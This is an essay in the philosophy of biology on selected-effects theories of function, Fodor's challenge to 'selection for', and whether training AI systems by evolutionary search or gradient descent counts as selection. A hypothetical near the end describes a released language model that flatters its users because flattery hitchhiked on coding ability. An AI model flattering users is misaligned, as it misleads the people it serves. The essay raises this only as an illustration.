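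Garson's 2024 version therefore defines a population more narrowly. Its members must be of the same type, and they must affect one another's prospects by making shared resources harder or easier to use. Animals at a water hole meet this condition, whether they push each other aside or help each other drink. Rocks in a tumbler do not, because a hard rock that grinds down a soft one doesn't use up anything the soft one needs.

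Bourrat (2021) objected that biologists use several definitions of a population and that Garson had chosen one without justification. Garson replies that functions are supposed to be independent of what investigators think. Whether animals interact doesn't depend on investigators, but someone has to decide whether to count the wolves of Idaho or those of North America.

The requirement excludes the rocks, but it also excludes a case that Lewontin regarded as natural selection. Garson mentions two strains of bacteria that multiply at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other. They are not a population in Garson's sense, so whatever makes one strain multiply faster would have no function until food ran short. The requirement also makes the theory harder to apply to the brain, because it isn't obvious which resource the octopus's two connections share. It will also matter for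 whether AI training can produce functions.

Roloff instead objects that functions based on mere persistence explain less than functions based on reproduction and are at best a marginal case. But requiring reproduction doesn't rule out odd cases either. Garson cites clay crystals, which may undergo a kind of natural selection when they grow and split, though nobody attributes functions to them.

### Unknown and complicated histories

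Two centuries before Darwin, William Harvey worked out what the heart does. García-Valdecasas and Deacon object that, on the selected-effects theory, he could not have known the heart's function and was just lucky to be right. Garson's approach suggests an answer. The theory is meant to explain what functions are, and people can recognise a function without knowing that explanation, just as they could recognise water before they knew it was H₂O. Harvey found the heart's causal role, and a trait's causal role is usually good evidence of what it was selected for. The evidence is weaker if the trait has recently acquired a new use, because its present role may have nothing to do with why it spread.

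Other critics say that even when a trait's history is well known, it may not fit the theory. Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their ‘selected effect’ functions?*, argue that the theory works only if a trait's advantage stays the same as it spreads. Suppose biting flies evolve to prefer whichever coat pattern is most common. Stripes then deter flies only while striped animals are rare. Saying that stripes are for deterring flies would leave out the most important part of the explanation, which is that striped animals were rare.

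In the Gouldian finch of northern Australia, red-headed birds are aggressive and win nesting holes, while black-headed birds put more effort into raising young. Each type does better when it is rare, and there are about three black-headed birds for every red-headed one. Winning nesting holes would be the selected-effects function of the aggression, but that function doesn't explain why only a quarter of the birds are aggressive.

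Changing environments cause a similar problem. Suppose one type of organism has a relative reproductive output of 1 in good years and 0.5 in bad ones, while a more cautious type has 0.71 in both. The first type has the higher average, 0.75. But growth multiplies from year to year, so over one good year and one bad year the first type grows by a factor of 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 and the cautious type by 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.504. The cautious type gradually outcompetes the first, and its advantage in bad years isn't enough on its own to explain why.

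Kingsbury replies that a function was only ever part of the explanation. Millikan and Neander were also trying to explain why an individual has a trait, and Christie and colleagues changed the question to how common the trait is. A particular finch is aggressive partly because aggression won nesting holes for its ancestors. Okasha agrees that the explanation is partial and adds that this is true even in the simplest cases, because a full explanation would also mention the available mutations and the rival traits. The theory requires that we can infer a trait's function from its history, but not that we can reconstruct the history from the function.

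*Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection* asks why, if many factors are needed to explain how common a trait is, the selected effect should be singled out as the function. One reason is that the other factors often don't distinguish a trait from those that hitchhike with it. Suppose head colour plays no part in the finches' contests. Red feathers then have the same history as aggression, since both spread when rare and settle at the same stable level. Only the effect on nesting holes shows that aggression was selected for and red feathers hitchhiked.

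Okasha thinks a more serious problem remains for populations that never settle at a stable level. If the advantage keeps switching between two types, neither stays adapted to the other, and it is doubtful that their traits have functions at all.

Another difficulty is that selection comes in degrees, as John Matthewson points out in an argument that Kingsbury discusses. Nostril hairs keep out some dust, but losing them is far less harmful than the failure of the channel that carries chloride through cell membranes, which causes cystic fibrosis. Matthewson sees no principled threshold for how strong selection must be to give a trait a function, and suggests that functions may come in degrees too. Kingsbury proposes that any selection, however weak, is enough.

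But it is hard to be sure that a trait only hitchhiked. As Kingsbury acknowledges, nobody can show that heart sounds never helped any ancestor even slightly. Population size gives a rough threshold for how large a benefit must be to matter. If thumping had improved an animal's chances by one part in a billion in a population of ten thousand, chance would have outweighed the advantage. Thumping would once have helped, but that would explain almost nothing about why hearts that thump are common.

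## Is there always a fact about which trait was selected for?

If heart sounds once improved an animal's chances by one part in a billion, that is still a fact, even though nobody will ever discover it. But the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that when two traits always occur together, the theory of natural selection gives us no basis for saying that selection favoured one and not the other, even if we know how every animal lived and died. If he is right, the selected-effects theory of function fails too, because it needs facts about which trait was selected for.

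### Fodor's argument

Fodor made the argument in *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, a 2007 magazine essay that *Fodor's Folly* (2007) reprints beneath a hostile commentary. His main example comes from a 1979 paper by Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. Arches that hold up a dome always leave roughly triangular spaces between them, called spandrels, which artists often decorate. The spandrels in the cathedral of San Marco are a by-product, because the architect wanted arches to support the dome. Fodor asked what would settle whether the spandrels were a by-product if cathedrals grew in the wild, with no architect.

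In Fodor's view, animal breeders raise no such problem because, unlike nature, they have minds, and we can ask them which trait they were breeding for. He wrote "Search me" in answer to the question of whether selection favoured polar bears for being white or for matching their surroundings.

In 2010 Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini developed the argument in a book, *What Darwin Got Wrong*. Sober reconstructs it in five steps:

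1. If there was selection for one trait but not for another that occurs in exactly the same organisms, certain "what if" statements must be true. One might be that the first trait would still have spread if the two had come apart.
2. Those statements can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions, or if there are laws about which traits selection favours.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
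4. There are no such laws.
5. So there is never selection for one of these traits but not for the other.

Fodor defended the fourth step by pointing out that hardly any trait is better in general. There are many big creatures and many small ones, so "being big is better for fitness" is no more plausible as a law than "being small is better for fitness". He compared success in evolution to getting rich, which some people do by inheriting money, some by working and some by robbing. He argued that each case has its own explanation, but there is no general theory of getting rich.

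### Sober's reply

Sober accepts the first and third steps and rejects the second and fourth. He starts with Fodor's conclusion that there are no facts about selection for. Since selection for is a causal notion, this would mean that resistance to DDT never helped insects to survive. Biologists have excellent evidence that it did, so one of the premises must be false.

Fodor himself supplied a counterexample to the second step. He discussed a version of Sober's toy in which round red marbles and square marbles of other colours land on a filter with round holes. He agreed that the filter sorts by shape and not by colour, and he explained this by the filter's structure, since nothing square fits through a round hole. That structure is neither a mind nor a law about selection. Sober asks why similar mechanisms in nature couldn't also determine which trait was selected for. In a sprayed field,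 the mechanism would be the chemistry of DDT and of the enzyme that breaks it down.

Sober disputes the fourth step, arguing that Fodor's sample laws fail because they leave out the environment, which includes predators, diseases and the organism's other traits. His example of a generalisation that includes the relevant conditions is Ronald Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio. In a simplified version, every offspring has one mother and one father, mating is random, and sons take as many resources to raise as daughters. Some parents produce only sons and others only daughters. If males outnumber females, there will be selection for producing daughters.

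Suppose 60 males and 40 females have 120 offspring. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males average two offspring each and the females three. A parent with four daughters can therefore expect twelve grandchildren, compared with eight for a parent with four sons. If females become the majority, parents of sons can expect more grandchildren.

Fisher's model isn't specific to any species, place or time, and it supports "what if" statements. For example, if males had been in the minority, selection would have favoured producing sons. The model also holds regardless of which genes or hormones determine the sex of the offspring. Sober finds this ironic, because Fodor had argued in 1975 that higher-level sciences can have laws because they ignore such details.

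Sober thinks Fisher's result is mathematical, so one might object that it isn't a law, because laws have to be empirical. The argument fails either way. If mathematical truths can be laws, the fourth step is false. If they can't, the second step is false, because something that is neither a mind nor a law supports the "what if" statements.

Sober concedes that there is little to say about what all cases of "selection for" have in common. But a theory doesn't need a single formula for all of them. Physics has one law for gravity, another for electrical force, and a shared set of laws for what any force does to a moving body. Similarly, Fisher's model describes one source of selection, while other models describe the effects of fitness differences, whatever their source.

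One of Sober's examples concerns organisms that interact in pairs. Altruists pay a cost *c* to give their partner a benefit *b*, and selfish organisms give nothing. Let *r* be the chance that an altruist's partner is an altruist, minus the same chance for a selfish organism. Altruists then receive *rb* more than selfish organisms on average and pay *c*, so they have the higher average fitness exactly when

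*r* > *c*/*b*

If helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, there is selection of altruism only when *r* is more than a quarter. Sober uses this result to show that, contrary to Fodor's assumption, biologists can explain how common a trait is without first settling what there was selection for.

General models rarely identify the passengers, though. If all the parents that produced daughters also had pale eyes, Fisher's model would show that producing daughters helped them, but it doesn't cover eye colour. To call pale eyes a passenger, a biologist would need to know how eye colour affects that animal.

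### What Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini conceded

The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher reviewed the book and read it as denying any fact about which of two correlated traits causes reproductive success. According to Sober, they and several other critics thought the argument, if it worked, would mean that scientists in any field could not separate causes from correlates.

In the paperback edition of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini denied ever holding the view that Block and Kitcher had criticised, and called it preposterous. Elsewhere they had used the example of someone getting tipsy on whisky with ice. The person could find the cause by drinking the whisky without the ice, and then the ice water without the whisky. Scientists routinely run tests like this, but they complained that natural selection can't: "It can't look inside, and it can't run experiments".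 They argued that selection responds only to the correlation between a trait and fitness, and that two traits that always occur together have the same correlation with fitness.

This concession gives Sober most of what he needs. If there is a fact about which trait caused organisms to reproduce, then on his definition there is a fact about which trait there was selection for. Godfrey-Smith argues in *It Got Eaten* that selection requires nothing further. Suppose that the colour of an animal's skin always goes with the colour of some internal organ. A predator spots a badly camouflaged animal because of its skin colour and eats it. The colour of the organ made no difference. The same can be true of a thousand animals, and the better camouflaged ones will then become more common without anything having to identify which colour caused the deaths.

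Godfrey-Smith adds that anyone who still thinks the word "selection" suggests agency can avoid it. They can say instead that skin colour helped the animals to escape predators, and that organ colour spread because offspring inherited it together with skin colour. Lewontin, who reviewed the book for the New York Review of Books, also thought that scientists' metaphors cause much misunderstanding, and gave "natural selection" as the most famous example.

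We can find out which trait made the difference by looking at what each one does. Blackburn (2007), in *Letters*, points out that eyes contain proteins called crystallins, which make an animal slightly heavier. If the advantage of eyes were their weight, they would be just as useful on a flatfish's underside, but adult flatfish have both eyes on the upper side, where they can see.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also objected to Sober's definition. If "selected for" means "caused reproductive success", then causing reproductive success can't explain why a trait was selected for, just as being an unmarried man can't explain why somebody is a bachelor. That is correct, but biologists mainly want to explain why a trait is common. Resistance kept insects alive, which helps to explain why most insects in the field later had it. That outcome doesn't follow by definition, because the offspring might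 not have inherited the resistance.

Their remaining doubt was about laws. The law of gravity involves only masses and distances, they argued, whereas a law of evolution would have to cover every kind of creature and environment separately. Fisher's model doesn't, since it involves only parents, the resources they put into offspring, and the numbers of each sex. They replied that such models don't describe causal mechanisms. Biologists do have to check whether a model's assumptions fit a real population, but the same goes for idealised models in physics.

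They accepted that white polar bears did better because they went unnoticed by predators and could creep up on prey. They considered this natural history and denied that any theory covers all such stories. Even if they are right, there can still be a fact in each case about which trait helped.

Even in selective breeding, the breeder's intentions probably don't settle which trait was selected for, although Fodor supposed they do. He wrote that curly tails in Belyaev's foxes don't enhance fitness and just happen to be linked to tameness. Tim Lewens, in another of the 2007 letters, noted that this explanation relies on fitness and linkage, not on anybody's intentions. If Belyaev's testers did favour attractive pups without knowing it, asking them what they were selecting for would have given the wrong answer.

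### Is selection a cause at all?

In *The Trials of Life* (2002), Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and André Ariew argued that natural selection is not a cause. On their statistical view, it summarises what happens to many individual organisms. An insurer's table might show that smokers in a town die at twice the rate of non-smokers. That death rate summarises heart attacks and cancers and is useful for prediction, but it doesn't cause any deaths. On the statistical view, a trait's fitness is the same kind of summary.

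This view threatens the distinction less than it seems to. Its supporters can agree that DDT killed particular insects because they lacked an enzyme. They deny only that selection acted on the whole population as a further cause. Huneman (2011) accepts that selection isn't an extra cause beyond what happens between individual organisms, but argues that it is still causal because it consists in the difference that traits and gene variants make to how common they become.

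Experiments support Huneman's position. When Andersson lengthened the tails of widowbirds, their mating success changed, and if a farmer stops spraying, resistant insects lose their advantage. A supporter of the statistical view could reply that these interventions work only through individual birds and insects. But temperature is likewise a summary of molecular motion, and we still accept that raising a rail's temperature makes it expand.

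Lewens later made a different criticism in *The natures of selection* (2010). Sober describes selection as a force, like the forces of physics. According to Lewens, Sober sometimes means that organisms differ in fitness, and sometimes that there is selection for particular properties. There can be selection for properties even when organisms do not differ in fitness, as Sober's comparison of fitness with life expectancy shows. A smoker who stays at home and a non-smoker who rides a motorcycle may have the same life expectancy but face different dangers.

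The two types whose differences in resistance to predators and disease cancelled out are a biological example. They had the same overall fitness, so the force of selection was zero in the first sense, but in the second sense there were two forces, one favouring each kind of resistance. Lewens has found a real ambiguity, but it affects the phrase "the force of selection" more than Sober's two definitions, which already separate average fitness from causes.

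Lewens also argued that there is no principled list of the properties that contribute to an organism's fitness. In the wolves whose long legs help them only by making them faster, a list that includes both leg length and speed counts one benefit twice. If we include only one property, we have to choose which, and stride length and the number of deer caught are candidates too. There may well be no answer to how many traits selection favoured in these wolves. But "long legs helped wolves to survive" is true without a complete list, and it remains true when we add that they helped by increasing speed.

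Lewens raises a third problem, which concerns chance. Suppose that one type of organism always has two offspring, while another has none or four with equal probability, so both average two. If a population starts with one of each, the steady type makes up either all of the next generation (2 out of 2) or a third of it (2 out of 6). Its expected share is therefore two thirds, up from a half. With ten of each type at the start, the expected share is only about 51%.

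The steady type has a predictable advantage, as we expect from selection. But the advantage comes from random variation in the number of offspring and shrinks as the population grows, as we expect from drift. Lewens concludes that selection and drift can't be separated in the way Sober hoped. There is still a fact about what helped, namely having a steady number of offspring. But to describe it as a difference in fitness, we have to let fitness depend on the variability in the number of offspring as well as the average.

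### Warm, heavy or fitness-enhancing?

The "what if" test works well for the polar bear's coat, which is both warm and heavy. A heavy coat that was not warm would not have spread, but a warm, light one would have, so there was selection for warmth and not for weight.

Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths applied the same test to "warm" and "fitness-enhancing" in *The Misuse of Sober's Selection of/Selection for Distinction* (1995), which Artiga discusses at length. The coat would not have spread if it had been warm without enhancing fitness, but it would have spread if it had enhanced fitness without being warm. The test therefore implies that there was selection for a fitness-enhancing coat and not for a warm one. This argument would work for every trait, so there would never have been selection for warmth, speed or camouflage, only for the enhancement of fitness. Philosophers who use the test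 to decide whether a frog snaps at flies, food or dark specks face the same difficulty.

Goode and Griffiths concluded that the test works only for properties at the same level of explanation. We call the coat "fitness-enhancing" to say that it helped, and "warm" to say how. The two descriptions are compatible, so we shouldn't have to choose between them. They compared this with a toy that detects light and lets only red balls through. There is selection for redness as opposed to blueness, and for colour as opposed to size, so it would be a mistake to treat redness and colour as alternatives.

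Artiga replies that the two cases differ. A ball can't be red without being coloured, but a coat can be warm without enhancing fitness, since it could be a burden in a hot country, and it can enhance fitness without being warm. So the comparison with red and coloured doesn't explain why the test goes wrong.

The objection shows that warmth alone doesn't guarantee an advantage, but selection for a trait always depends on the surroundings and the available alternatives. Other things being equal, a warm coat does give an advantage to an Arctic bear whose rivals lose heat through thinner coats. That would change only if the climate or the rivals were different. Goode and Griffiths could therefore reply that warmth guarantees the advantage once we hold both fixed. Artiga allows that his argument may not be decisive for this pair, because philosophers disagree about what kind of property fitness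 is.

Artiga points out that a proper test changes one property, keeps the other causes as they were, and checks whether the outcome is the same. This separates properties that made a difference, such as size in Sober's toy, from properties that did not, such as colour. It can't be expected to choose between two properties that both made a difference. Moving the bear to a hot country to make its warm coat useless changes another cause, so the result doesn't count against warmth.

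Fodor's question about white fur and camouflage has a similar solution. Lewens proposed dyeing polar bears green. If they survived and reproduced as well as before, this would be evidence that whiteness had merely come along with warm fur. If they did worse, we could not tell from the experiment whether this was because they were no longer white or because they no longer matched the snow. Lewens saw no need to choose, because being white is how polar bears match the snow.

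Blackburn thought that comparisons with other species do give a single answer. Ptarmigan and mountain hares change colour with the seasons. Camouflage helps all these animals, while being white helps only against a white background, which is good evidence that whiteness has no benefit of its own. But whiteness still isn't a passenger in polar bears, because it hid them and so caused them to survive, just as long legs caused the wolves to survive.

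### Traits that cannot change alone

Lewontin argued in the 1970s that selection can shape a trait only if some ways of changing it leave the rest of the organism more or less intact. He called this condition quasi-independence. If every mutation that lengthened a wolf's legs also badly weakened its heart, long legs would not spread, however useful they were in themselves.

The condition limits what selection can produce, but a trait that doesn't meet it can still be helpful or harmful. Fodor conflated these two issues when he wrote that evolution can select for a trait only if its interactions with other traits can be discounted. Sober replied that correlations affect whether a favoured trait becomes common, not whether selection favours it. For example, disease resistance helped every zebra that had it, even while vulnerability to disease was spreading along with speed.

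Two features can be inseparable and still do different things. Arches that support a dome always have spandrels, the spaces between them, so nobody can use the "what if" test to compare a dome that has only one of the two. But an engineer who knows how the structure works can still determine that the arches carry the weight and the spandrels carry none.

Near-independence matters more when we decide what to count as a trait. Gould and Lewontin's example is the human chin. The lower jaw develops from two growth regions, one of which holds the teeth, and the chin results from how they grow relative to each other. If selection changed one or both regions, there may have been no selection for the chin itself, even though we have a word for it.

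Two traits can also help only in combination, as the *KEL1* and *HSL7* mutations did in yeast. Suppose that organisms with both of two genes, A and B, have a fitness of 1.04 and organisms with neither have 1.00. Researchers who disable each gene in turn might find any of these patterns:

| Fitness with A only | Fitness with B only | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 1.00 | A alone, and B is a passenger |
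| 1.01 | 1.03 | Both, A by 0.01 and B by 0.03 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | A and B, but only together |
| 1.04 | 1.04 | Either one would have been enough |

In the third row, an organism with both genes loses the whole benefit of 0.04 if either gene is removed. Adding the two losses gives 0.08, twice the benefit. We could credit each gene with 0.02, but nothing in the biology makes that division correct. There was selection for the combination, and for each gene in organisms that had the other, but there is no fact about how much of the benefit is due to each gene.

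In the fourth row, disabling either gene alone does no harm, so testing the genes separately would suggest that both are passengers, but disabling both shows that this is wrong. Which gene protected the organism may depend on the order of events. If A's enzyme destroys a poison before the poison reaches B's enzyme, then A protected the organism and B was a spare. If both enzymes reach the poison together and either would have been enough, there may be no reason to credit one rather than the other.

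### Missing facts and missing evidence

Some questions about selection have no answer because they don't compare two different properties. If "keeps heat in" and "is warm" are two descriptions of the same feature of a bear's coat, selection can't have favoured one over the other. Other questions are about finer differences than those that existed among the animals. Suppose the bears that froze all had much thinner coats than the survivors. The deaths then show that a thick coat helped, but if no bear had a coat of 4.9 centimetres, there may have been no selection for a coat of five centimetres over one of 4.9.

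Pumping and thumping are different properties with different effects, so there is a definite answer to which of them helped an animal survive. The same is true of DDT resistance and any paleness that only came with it. If every resistant insect in the field was pale, the answer would be harder to find, but there would still be one.

Biologists sometimes can't find out which trait was selected for because the evidence is gone. They can muffle or stop a heart today, but the animals in which hearts first spread had different bodies and rivals, so a present-day experiment is a guide to that history only if the relevant conditions were similar. Researchers can't go back to the first animals with hearts as they can to the frozen ancestor in yeast experiments.

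## Does the training of an AI system count as selection?

AI developers can save a copy of a system at every stage of its training and test each copy, much as yeast biologists do with frozen samples. This makes a trained system's history much easier to recover than the evolutionary history of the heart. It is less clear whether this history counts as selection, because some training methods copy whole candidates, as reproduction does, while others adjust a single candidate a little at a time.

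Most current AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through long chains of multiplications and additions. The numbers they multiply by are called weights, and a large network has billions of them. A language model is a network that takes text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) explains its training with the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*. If the model gives "way" a low probability after "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", training changes the weights so that the probability rises. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with new examples.

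### Evolutionary search copies whole candidates

A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection more directly. It scores a population of random candidates and copies the better ones more often. It then makes new candidates by mutation and by crossover, in which two candidates swap segments as chromosomes do.

In the early 1990s, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest designed a problem called Royal Road that should have suited genetic algorithms. *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* describes one version, in which each candidate is a string of 64 bits divided into eight blocks of eight. A block scores 8 points if all its bits are 1 and nothing otherwise, so the best string is all 1s and scores 64. The researchers expected different strings to complete different blocks, and crossover to then combine those blocks in one string.

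The algorithm was slow, at least partly because of hitchhiking. Suppose one string completes its third block while its fourth still contains several 0s. That string leaves many copies, so the 0s spread along with the successful block, and strings with a better fourth block disappear. Hitchhiking was worst near the completed block, because crossover rarely separates neighbouring bits.

Mitchell and colleagues compared the genetic algorithm with three hill climbers, which keep one string and change one bit at a time. They ran each method 200 times.

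| Method | Rule | Average number of strings scored before finding the best |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Copy and recombine high-scoring strings | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill climber | Flip a random bit, and keep the change unless the score falls | 6,179 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climber | Try every bit, and keep the best improvement | Never found within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climber | Keep each improvement as soon as it appears | Never found within 256,000 |

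In *Fitness Landscapes*, Mitchell and Forrest attribute the large gap between the hill climbers to how they treat changes that leave the score the same, as most changes to an unfinished block do. The random-mutation climber accepts these changes and can keep altering the string until the block is complete, whereas the other two reject them and soon have to start again from a new random string.

In theory, a population could have been about nine times faster than the random-mutation climber. The climber needs about 301 trials to complete a single block. With eight blocks, only one trial in eight changes any particular block, and the search isn't finished until the last block is complete. The expected total is 301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or about 6,550 trials. Mitchell and colleagues also analysed an idealised genetic algorithm that draws a new string each time and saves every completed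 block. All eight blocks then get a fresh trial at every step, so the expected total is only about 700. This algorithm can't be used in practice, because it requires knowing in advance which blocks count. A real population loses most of the advantage when its members become near-copies of one successful string.

The researchers reduced hitchhiking by separating neighbouring blocks with 24 bits that had no effect on the score, using a larger population and making differences in fitness smaller. In the sweep formula, the spacers raised *r* and the weaker selection lowered *s*, and both changes make a block's neighbours less likely to spread with it. In a further version with 128 bits, weak selection and no spacers, the genetic algorithm did better than the random-mutation climber, reaching the third of four levels about twice as often. So copying whole candidates doesn't always slow a search,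 though it can when selection is strong.

### Surplus code

Researchers also evolve computer programs and formulas in this way. The programs tend to grow without scoring any better, which is known as bloat. *LLM-Meta-SR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard remedy, preferring the shorter of two programs with the same score. Without such a rule, a line that does nothing spreads whenever the rest of its program scores well. This hitchhiking explains how useless lines persist, but not why programs get longer. They get longer only if new versions add surplus code more often than they remove it.

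In recent systems, a language model receives existing programs and their scores and writes new versions, and the search keeps programs that do well. Zhang and colleagues found that language models tend to write overly long code here, so redundant or non-functional logic builds up. Van Stein and Kotthoff (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, also found that code became more complex with repeated prompting, and that the added complexity sometimes made it perform worse.

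Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of four such agents. On mathematical tasks, the best program was typically a third longer than the starting program. On programming-contest tasks, where the starting programs were already long, programs grew little. In a typical run, about 30% of added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

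About two thirds of the edits made more than one kind of change, and the search had to keep or reject each new program as a whole. In one run on a geometry problem, an edit deleted a program's entire final phase and changed several numerical settings. The score rose, but either change could have caused the increase, and the other could have been neutral or harmful. Making each change separately would show which one helped, much as crossing did for the yeast mutations.

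Pelleriti and colleagues ran a similar test on programs from the middle of a run, tuning each program's numerical settings over 24 trials without changing its structure. In 13 of the 15 cases where they made the comparison, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the entire run. The later structural changes were therefore not necessary for the final score in those cases. Some of them may still have been another way of achieving the same gain, so they were not necessarily all passengers.

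Even the evolution may be unnecessary. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested simpler methods, one of which asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. Because these programs don't descend from one another, surplus code can't build up over generations, but the winning program still includes any useless lines the model wrote.

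### Gradient descent adjusts each weight separately

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes natural selection and gradient descent in the same form:

Δ*θ* = *M f*

Here *θ* is a list of traits or weights, and *f* lists the slope of performance with respect to each one. The table *M* determines how far each slope moves each trait or weight. In natural selection, *M* contains the covariances between traits. In plain gradient descent, it has the step size on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so each weight's slope moves only that weight.

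In the sprayed field, paleness increased although its own slope was 0, because it was genetically correlated with the enzyme. If two weights have slopes of 0.5 and 0 and the step size is 0.5, gradient descent moves the first by 0.25 and leaves the second unchanged. Gradient descent therefore has little or no linkage of the kind that made the insects paler. A useless weight normally keeps the random value it had before training rather than hitchhiking on a useful one.

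Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argued that natural selection can't look inside organisms or run experiments. Gradient descent comes close to doing both. It calculates how the loss would change if one weight changed slightly and the others stayed the same. This calculation uses the network's structure, so it can distinguish two weights even if they have always risen together.

But a slope only describes the effect of a small change to one weight at the network's current settings. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, both exactly zero. Raising either one alone does nothing, so both slopes are zero and training changes neither weight, even if raising both would help. The *KEL1* and *HSL7* mutations in yeast had a similar relationship. Starting the weights at random values avoids this particular problem.

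Correlations in the training examples also remain. Suppose a network predicts whether a ball in Sober's toy will reach the bottom. One input is 1 for small balls and 0 for large ones, another is 1 for green balls and 0 for the rest, and the prediction is a weighted sum of the two. In the toy the two inputs are always equal, so training changes both weights by the same amount. If they start at zero, both end at 0.5, and the network would give a large green ball an even chance of falling through. The colour weight did not hitchhike, because using colour lowered the loss, even though colour has no effect on whether a ball falls.

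Pleiotropy, on the other hand, is common, because a network uses many of the same weights for very different inputs. For example, suppose a single weight *w* determines two outputs, *u* = *w* and *v* = 2*w*. The loss, (*u* − 1)², depends only on *u*. If *w* starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the first step raises *w* to 0.2 and *v* to 0.4. By the end of training, *w* is close to 1 and *v* is close to 2, although nothing in training rewarded any value of *v*.

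More training can remove such a side effect if another weight can compensate. Suppose *v* = 2*w* + *c*. Training does not change *c* as long as the loss does not depend on *v*. If developers add a penalty for values of *v* far from zero, *c* can fall to −2 while *w* stays at 1, which brings *v* to zero. Similarly, some people with sickle-cell disease have a second genetic difference that keeps them making fetal haemoglobin, which reduces the harm but leaves the sickle-cell mutation in place.

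Many developers supplement plain gradient descent with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. If each step shrinks weights by 0.01%, a weight with no effect on the loss keeps 37% of its starting value after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000. Weight decay gradually removes these useless weights, while useful ones survive because gradient descent keeps pushing them away from zero.

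Sampling noise has the opposite effect. Training usually estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples. A weight that never affects the output has a slope of zero in every batch, but almost every batch pushes a weight that helps with some examples and does equal harm with others, in a direction that depends on the examples in the batch. Such a weight can wander, much as a neutral variant drifts, and larger batches reduce the wandering.

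The common training method Adam also divides each weight's step by a measure of the size of its recent slopes, so a weight with a tiny but consistent effect on the loss can move about as fast as one with a large effect. Adam still uses each weight's own slopes, so it doesn't bring back the kind of linkage that made the insects paler.

### Choosing among finished models

A later stage of training can again copy whole candidates. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) analyses population-based training, in which many networks learn by gradient descent at the same time. At intervals, the method replaces some networks with copies of others, copying high-scoring ones more often. In the paper's version, it copies a network about 2.7 times as often as one that scores a point lower. Only training settings such as the step size mutate, so every weight in a successful network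 spreads, including any useless ones.

Developers do something similar when they train several versions of a model, test them and release one. Suppose a company has ten versions and releases the best at writing code. Two of the ten also flatter their users, for reasons unrelated to coding. The chance that the company releases a flattering version is 20%, so flattery gains nothing on average, just like a neutral variant near a helpful mutation. But if the best coder is one of those two, every user gets a model that flatters. In that case there was selection of flattery, but selection for coding ability only.

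Whether this continues over generations depends on how the company builds its next model. If it starts from the released model's weights, the flattery may be passed on. If it starts again from random weights and unrelated data, the released model has no descendants. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) also treats these questions separately. It proves which differences in the world a language model must register to reach the lowest possible training loss, but its conclusions about competition between lineages of models require further assumptions about heredity, variation and selection.

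### Does training give a network's parts functions?

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have internal states that represent the world. Some theories of representation require such states to have functions, which normally come from natural selection. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that training is a form of artificial selection, and that a weight configuration's function is its role in lowering the loss. In their view, the main difference from natural selection is that mutations are random, while gradient descent moves weights towards lower loss. They don't think this matters, because in both processes it is clear what the goal is and what would count as pursuing it normally or abnormally.

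They are probably right about randomness. If mutations had tended to produce better pumps, pumping would still explain why animals have hearts. But "its role in lowering the loss" could mean only that the loss would rise without the configuration, which is a causal-role function and requires no history. It could also mean a selected-effects function, which requires that past effects explain why the weights have their present values. Gradient descent supplies such an explanation, since each weight moved as it did because of its estimated effect on the loss.

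A more serious difference is that gradient descent changes a single network slightly at each step, with no population of competing networks. Sober's definition of selection for a trait and Garson's theory of function both require actual rivals, and Garson's theory also requires that the rivals share resources. In the Price equation, the covariance between trait and fitness is zero when there is only one individual, so the whole change falls into the second term, transmission. Frank gets from natural selection to gradient descent by letting the variation in the population shrink towards nothing, so the formula they share doesn't show that gradient descent involves rivals.

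Garson's theory counts retention as well as copying as selection, so one reply is that the competing variants are inside the network. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, suggest that a large network starts with many random weight patterns, and that gradient descent strengthens those that reduce error and weakens the rest. This happens only once, because no new variation arises to replace what training has used up. They describe a similar process in the developing brain, which grows too many connections and then prunes the weaker ones.

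These patterns might even share a resource, as Garson requires. Suppose a network's output is the sum of two weights and should be 1. Training changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error. If the first weight has already reached 0.9 and the second is still at zero, training changes the second only a tenth as much as it would if both were at zero. The remaining error is like a limited food supply, because whatever one weight corrects is no longer there for the other.

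This reply works best when training mostly strengthens patterns that were there at the start, but training can also build new ones. If a weight starts at 0.01 and ends at 0.7, it is odd to say that training retained the value 0.7. The reply also requires deciding what counts as one pattern, and a network can be divided up in many ways.

If we dropped the requirement of real rivals and asked only that nearby values of the weight would have done worse, we would also have to give a function to the position of a ball that has rolled into a valley. The ball moves in whichever direction lowers it, but nobody thinks that its position has the function of keeping it low. The hard rocks on the beach caused the same difficulty for Garson's original theory.

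Another reply is that designers can give things functions. The first corkscrew had no ancestors or rivals, but it was for opening bottles because its maker designed it for that purpose. Engineers choose a network's training examples and loss, and they keep the network if it does what they want, whereas nobody made such choices for the rolling ball.

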